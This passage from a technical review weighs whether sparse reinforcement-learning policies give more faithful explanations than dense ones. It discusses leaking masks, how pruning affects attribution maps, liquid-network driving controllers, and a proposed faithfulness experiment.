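| HypeRL | −70.4 ± 6.2 | −34.2 ± 1.3 |
| SUNRISE | −143.0 ± 77.9 | −49.3 ± 7.4 |
| Sparse polynomial | −186.4 ± 66.8 | −69.0 ± 2.2 |
| TD3 | −207.9 ± 48.5 | −76.5 ± 5.5 |

The polynomial again scored better than TD3 on average, though on the first task the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. It scored well below the methods that use several networks together or networks that adapt their weights to μ.

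In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky task, giving the polynomial policy a wrong value of μ barely changed its performance. Botteghi and colleagues read the policy's formula and found that the coefficients of the terms containing μ were close to zero. The policy had hardly learned to use μ, which made it robust to errors in μ but may also have limited its performance when μ was correct.

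## Whether sparsity makes explanations more faithful

A reader of the six-term formula for the flame-front actuator knows for certain which sensors cannot affect it. A heatmap of an ordinary neural network gives no such certainty. The general argument for sparse policies tries to extend this advantage to larger networks. It has three premises:

1. A dense policy uses every input a little, so any short explanation of it leaves something out.
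2. An input with no connection to the output cannot affect the action, so an explanation that gives it zero importance is exactly right.
3. Many tasks require only a few inputs at a time.

If all three are true, sparse policies can have explanations that are both short and faithful, while dense policies cannot.

### Small influences in dense policies

Small influences matter because they can add up. Suppose a robot's policy has 64 inputs. One can shift the difference between two actions' logits by up to 3, and each of the other 63 can shift it by up to 0.1. An explanation that shows only the first input leaves out inputs that can together shift the difference by up to 6.3, more than twice as much as the input it shows.

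However, a model that uses every feature may need only a few of them to reach a particular decision. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measures this for classifiers with named features, such as models that assess loan applications. It chooses a reference input, such as a typical applicant, and counts the fewest features that must change to flip the decision. Its measure SEV⁻ starts from the actual input and moves features to their reference values, while SEV⁺ starts from the reference and moves features to their actual values.

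In the near state of the braking example, with the far state as the reference, policy B has an SEV⁻ of 2, because both inputs have to change before the car drives on. Its SEV⁺ is 1, because either input alone makes it brake. Sun and colleagues found that most common types of model already have low SEVs, even when they are not sparse. They also trained models to have lower SEVs without losing accuracy.

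This result weakens the premise about dense policies but doesn't refute it. "A longer credit history would have reversed the decision" can be a true and useful answer for a loan applicant, but other features may also affect the decision. In the robot's policy, changing the main input might flip the action, and so might changing the other 63 inputs together. A short explanation of a dense policy can therefore be true without listing every input that matters.

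### Exact zeros and leaking masks

A network can lose most of its weights and still be connected to every input. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that networks can be 80% to 90% sparse with minimal loss of performance. Suppose a first layer connects 64 inputs to 256 units, and pruning removes 90% of its weights at random. The chance that a given input loses all its connections is 0.9²⁵⁶, or about two in a trillion. Pruning the smallest weights can remove whole inputs, as it did in Cart-Pole, but the pruned network has to be checked to confirm this.

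A policy can also compute a mask that hides different inputs in different states. If the network that computes the mask receives the whole state, the mask can leak information about the inputs it hides. For example, a car's mask might always hide the distance to an obstacle and show the light only when that distance is less than 10. If the rest of the policy brakes only when it receives the light's value as "on", braking depends on the distance even though the distance is always hidden.

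| Distance | Light | Does the mask show the light? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | on | yes | brakes |
| 16 | off | no | drives on |
| 4 | off | yes | drives on |
| 16 | on | no | drives on |

Policy C uses both the light and the obstacle. In the near state, the explanation would show only the light, yet moving the obstacle away would make the car drive on, even with the light still on.

A leak can even carry all the information. If the car had a power lamp that was always on, the mask could show the lamp only when the obstacle was near, and the policy could brake whenever it received the lamp's signal. The distance alone would then control the braking, but the explanation would show only the lamp.

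*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses masks that could leak in this way. Its agents receive several kinds of reward. For each kind, a network computes a mask from the full state and applies it to the agent's internal representation of that state. Training encourages each mask to keep only the information needed to predict its reward. But because the mask network receives the full state, a hidden part of the state can still influence which other parts get through, as in the ten-patch racing agent.

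Counting the mask's own inputs as part of the explanation makes the explanation faithful again, but also long if the mask depends on the whole state. A better solution is to restrict what the mask can depend on. Horsch and colleagues do this by computing each first-layer switch from only two tokens, though switches in later layers can still depend on more inputs.

*LookThere! Sparse Vision by Reinforced Selection* (2026) applies a related idea to image recognition. One network selects regions and another processes them, and neither receives the full high-resolution image. The choice of regions can still carry information about whatever the first network receives. According to the paper, when data are scarce, the second network may compensate for poor selections in ways that fail on new images.

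Leakage can be measured by changing only the hidden inputs and letting the policy recompute its mask:

leakage = P(π(s′) ≠ π(s)), where s′ differs from s only in the hidden inputs

If the mask were held fixed, a deterministic policy would never change its action in this test, so any change must come through the mask. For the leaking car in the near state, moving the obstacle to 16 always changes the action, so the leakage is 1.

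Used and unused inputs are also harder to separate in images. If three convolutional layers with 3 × 3 windows come before the mask, each token depends on 7 × 7 pixels, and neighbouring tokens share most of them. Closing one token's connections doesn't cut off its pixels, because they still feed the tokens next to it. Horsch and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fairly localised and separate features. There is still a weaker guarantee that a pixel has no effect through the open connections if every token that covers it is closed. An explanation based on this rule has to mark a larger area than the open tokens alone suggest.

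### Tasks that need many inputs

As Horsch and colleagues point out, solving a maze can require almost the whole picture, so a short list of pixels would be an inaccurate explanation of any agent that solves mazes reliably.

A defender of sparse policies can accept this. The explanation of a maze move is long because the move depends on most of the maze, and a method that shows this is working correctly. "The shortest route leads left" is shorter, but finding the shortest route still requires most of the maze.

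Inputs that a task needs only rarely are a harder problem. Suppose a penalty subtracts α from the agent's reward at each step that a pedestrian sensor stays connected, and the sensor prevents a loss of 1 in one step out of 10,000. Dropping the sensor then raises the penalized reward if α is greater than 0.0001. A mask that changes from state to state could connect the sensor only in emergencies, but detecting an emergency usually requires the sensor's own signal.

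### A new policy with an arbitrary choice of inputs

Even if the argument holds for sparse policies, explaining a sparse policy doesn't explain the dense policy it was compressed from. Compression can change a network's attributions while barely changing its performance. In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020), removing 60% of an image classifier's weights lowered its accuracy only from 73.37% to 73.31%, but lowered a score for its attribution maps from 81.6 to 76.0. The best version of the paper's method, which is designed to preserve the maps, kept the score at 80.9.

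If the dense policy is not yet in use, the simplest solution is to deploy the sparse policy instead, so that the explanation describes the policy driving the car. This doesn't help an investigator who wants to know why a car failed to brake last week, because they have to explain the policy that was driving then.

When inputs carry the same information, which one a sparse policy uses can also be arbitrary. In ordinary driving, neither the reward nor a penalty on inputs favours policy A (distance only) over policy D (light only), so the random starting weights may determine which one training produces.

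The choice matters when the bulb fails, because policy D will then hit the obstacle. If each signal independently failed to report a near obstacle 1% of the time, policies A and D would each miss 1% of obstacles, but policy B, which brakes on either signal, would miss only 0.01%. A penalty that removed one of policy B's inputs would make the car 100 times as likely to miss an obstacle. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) similarly warns that networks with 95% fewer parameters can be more susceptible to disturbances.

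This is an objection to the sparse policy rather than to its explanation. If an explanation of policy D shows only the light, it is faithful, and it gives an engineer a reason to worry that the bulb could fail. The engineer could remove the light from the inputs, or include faulty lights in training so that policy A earns more reward. Training several sparse policies from different random starts would help show whether the choice of input was arbitrary.

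### Neural circuit policies and liquid networks

The closest comparisons of sparse and dense policies come from driving. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020), Lechner, Hasani and colleagues built a sparse controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections, which turns 32 features of a camera image into steering commands. AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020) quotes Hasani saying that the networks focus on the curbside and the horizon. *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021) reports a similar result for a drone flying towards a red cube. The saliency map of a neural circuit policy marked the cube, but those of other networks did not.

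These controllers have sparse wiring, but they also have unusual "liquid" neurons. The activity x of such a neuron changes at the rate

dx/dt = −sigmoid(f)x + tanh(u)e

where u depends on the inputs and e is a constant. In an ordinary neuron of this type f is also constant, but in a liquid neuron f depends on the inputs, so the neuron's speed of response varies.

Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses*, tested the wiring and the neuron type separately. They trained networks to copy human drivers, then ran each one in a simulator 125 times for each season and noise level. The table gives the share of summer runs under heavy camera noise that ended in a crash, and the average correlation between the neurons' activity and the car's path.

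| Neurons | Wiring | Connections | Crashes | Correlation, summer | Correlation, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 liquid | Sparse | 444 | 11% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 19 liquid | Full | 1,577 | 18% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 19 ordinary | Sparse | 444 | 20% | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 64 ordinary | Sparse | 1,700 | 5% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 64 ordinary | Full | 8,192 | 68% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Sparse wiring made ordinary networks much safer and strengthened the correlation between their neurons' activity and the road. In liquid networks, it reduced crashes but did not strengthen that correlation.

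Farsang and colleagues also compared each network's saliency maps with and without noise, and the sparse liquid network's maps changed least. In the paper's examples, the sparse networks' maps highlighted the road and its edges, while the fully connected networks' maps also highlighted irrelevant areas.

These maps are weak evidence of faithfulness, because an uninformative map can be just as stable. The mapping method also uses only the convolutional network that processes the image before the controller receives it. Randomizing all the controller's weights would therefore leave the map of a given image unchanged, so the map cannot show how the controller uses the image. Sparse wiring in the controller doesn't necessarily stop any pixel from affecting its output, because each image feature combines many pixels.

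Later work suggests that stable maps don't require sparse wiring. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) compared fully connected networks of 19 neurons. Networks with two liquid mechanisms had more stable maps under noise than LSTMs and GRUs, two standard networks with memory. The average correlation between neuron activity and the car's path in winter reached 0.77, compared with 0.43 for LSTMs. The comparison included no sparse networks, so sparse wiring might still have improved the maps.

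### Attributions before and after pruning

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, repeatedly pruned and retrained an image classifier with ten classes. With 70% of its weights removed, its accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 84.2% before pruning. They then tested the faithfulness of importance maps for the dense and sparse versions by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest, filling the gaps with neutral values such as the average of neighbouring pixels, and measuring how quickly accuracy fell.

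Gradient maps scored best on the faithfulness test at 20% pruning. Integrated gradients hardly improved up to that point and scored best at 50% to 70%, where the maps looked noisier and therefore less plausible. *Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also reports that pruning made saliency maps more faithful for traffic-sign classifiers.

These gains could partly reflect fragility, because a pruned network might lose accuracy faster whichever pixels disappear. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, checked for this by comparing each map with a random order of pixels, and also gave a dense network the same extra training as the pruned networks. The deletion gain in the table is the area under the curve for a random order minus the area for the map, so higher is better. The last column gives the share of accuracy remaining after Zhang replaced a random 10% of the network's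 internal nodes with their average activity.

| Network | Deletion gain over random order | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.18 | 76% |
| Dense, extra training | 0.18 | 74% |
| 70% pruned | 0.14 | 50% |
| 90% pruned | 0.01 | 2% |

The pruned networks seemed to have better maps on the plain deletion test, but their maps had a smaller advantage over deleting inputs in a random order. A faster fall in confidence is therefore not enough evidence of a better map. The tiny gain at 90% doesn't prove those maps were wrong, since the test cannot separate good maps from bad ones if the network fails no matter which inputs are deleted. The experiment with ten kinds of image has no reported comparison with a random order, so the pruned networks' fragility could explain some of its gains.

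Zhang also looked for the smallest set of nodes that reproduces a network's decisions about one class of image. These sets contained 15.0% of the nodes in the dense network and 15.8% in the two pruned networks in the table, so pruning did not simplify the decisions. Zhang contrasts this result with an earlier study of small language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. The circuits in those models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same training loss.

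Zhang hypothesises that a network that is sparse during training can organise its computation around that limit, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without it. If so, learning masks during reinforcement learning is more promising than pruning a finished policy.

The effect of pruning on faithfulness also depends on the method. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) tested medical image classifiers and found that removing the smallest weights preserved faithfulness at low to moderate sparsity, but faithfulness collapsed at high sparsity. Random pruning brought the faithfulness score close to zero almost immediately, while methods guided by gradients preserved it best. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) found that removing attention layers from language models can make explanations less faithful, and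 that changes in faithfulness did not consistently follow changes in accuracy.

*Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2025) concludes that small digit classifiers preserve their reasoning after losing 95% of their weights. But the evidence is mainly that their saliency maps look alike before and after, and the networks could still use the marked pixels differently.

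### Trade-offs between short, faithful and robust explanations

The value of a short explanation depends on how it is used. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) built attributions that balanced faithfulness, robustness and simplicity differently, then tested them on simulated users and afterward on people. Faithfulness mattered for predicting a model's decisions and for checking whether it had used a forbidden feature. Robustness mattered for predicting how a decision would change if the input changed. The value of sparsity depended on how much information users could handle.

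An inspector who wants to know whether a car uses the warning light needs a faithful explanation, even if it is long. If the policy is dense, a shortened explanation could omit the light. A policy that actually uses few inputs reduces this conflict between brevity and faithfulness, because a short explanation has less to omit.

### An experiment on sparse and dense policies

No published study appears to have scored sparse and dense reinforcement learning policies on the same faithfulness test. The driving experiments measured how stable the maps were for networks trained by imitation, and Horsch and colleagues judged their maps by eye.

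A direct test could use versions of dodgeball and maze in which the experimenter can move individual objects or walls. The experimenter would train dense and masked agents from several random starts, then compare agents with similar returns, because masked agents otherwise play dodgeball much better than dense ones. The experimenter would apply the same attribution method to every agent and list the same number of most important objects for each.

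The experimenter would then move one object at a time and record how often the agent's action changes. If the list is faithful, the action should change often when a listed object moves and rarely when an unlisted one does. Both rates are needed because an agent that always took the same action would never respond to an unlisted object, whatever the list contained. Repeating the comparison with random lists of the same length would show how much of the result comes from the agent being easily disturbed by any change.

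Suppose a dense agent changes its action in 50% of tests with listed objects and 20% of tests with unlisted ones. A masked agent with rates of 20% and 8% would be less sensitive overall, but its list would be no better at separating important objects from unimportant ones, because the ratio between the rates is still 2.5. If the masked agent's rates were 50% and 2%, that would be good evidence that sparsity had made the short explanation more faithful.

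The test should also move several unlisted objects at once, to detect small influences that add up and inputs that can substitute for each other. The agents would recompute their masks after every move, so that any influence an unlisted object has through the mask counts as an error. Masked agents should need longer lists in maze than in dodgeball to reach the same low error rate for unlisted objects.
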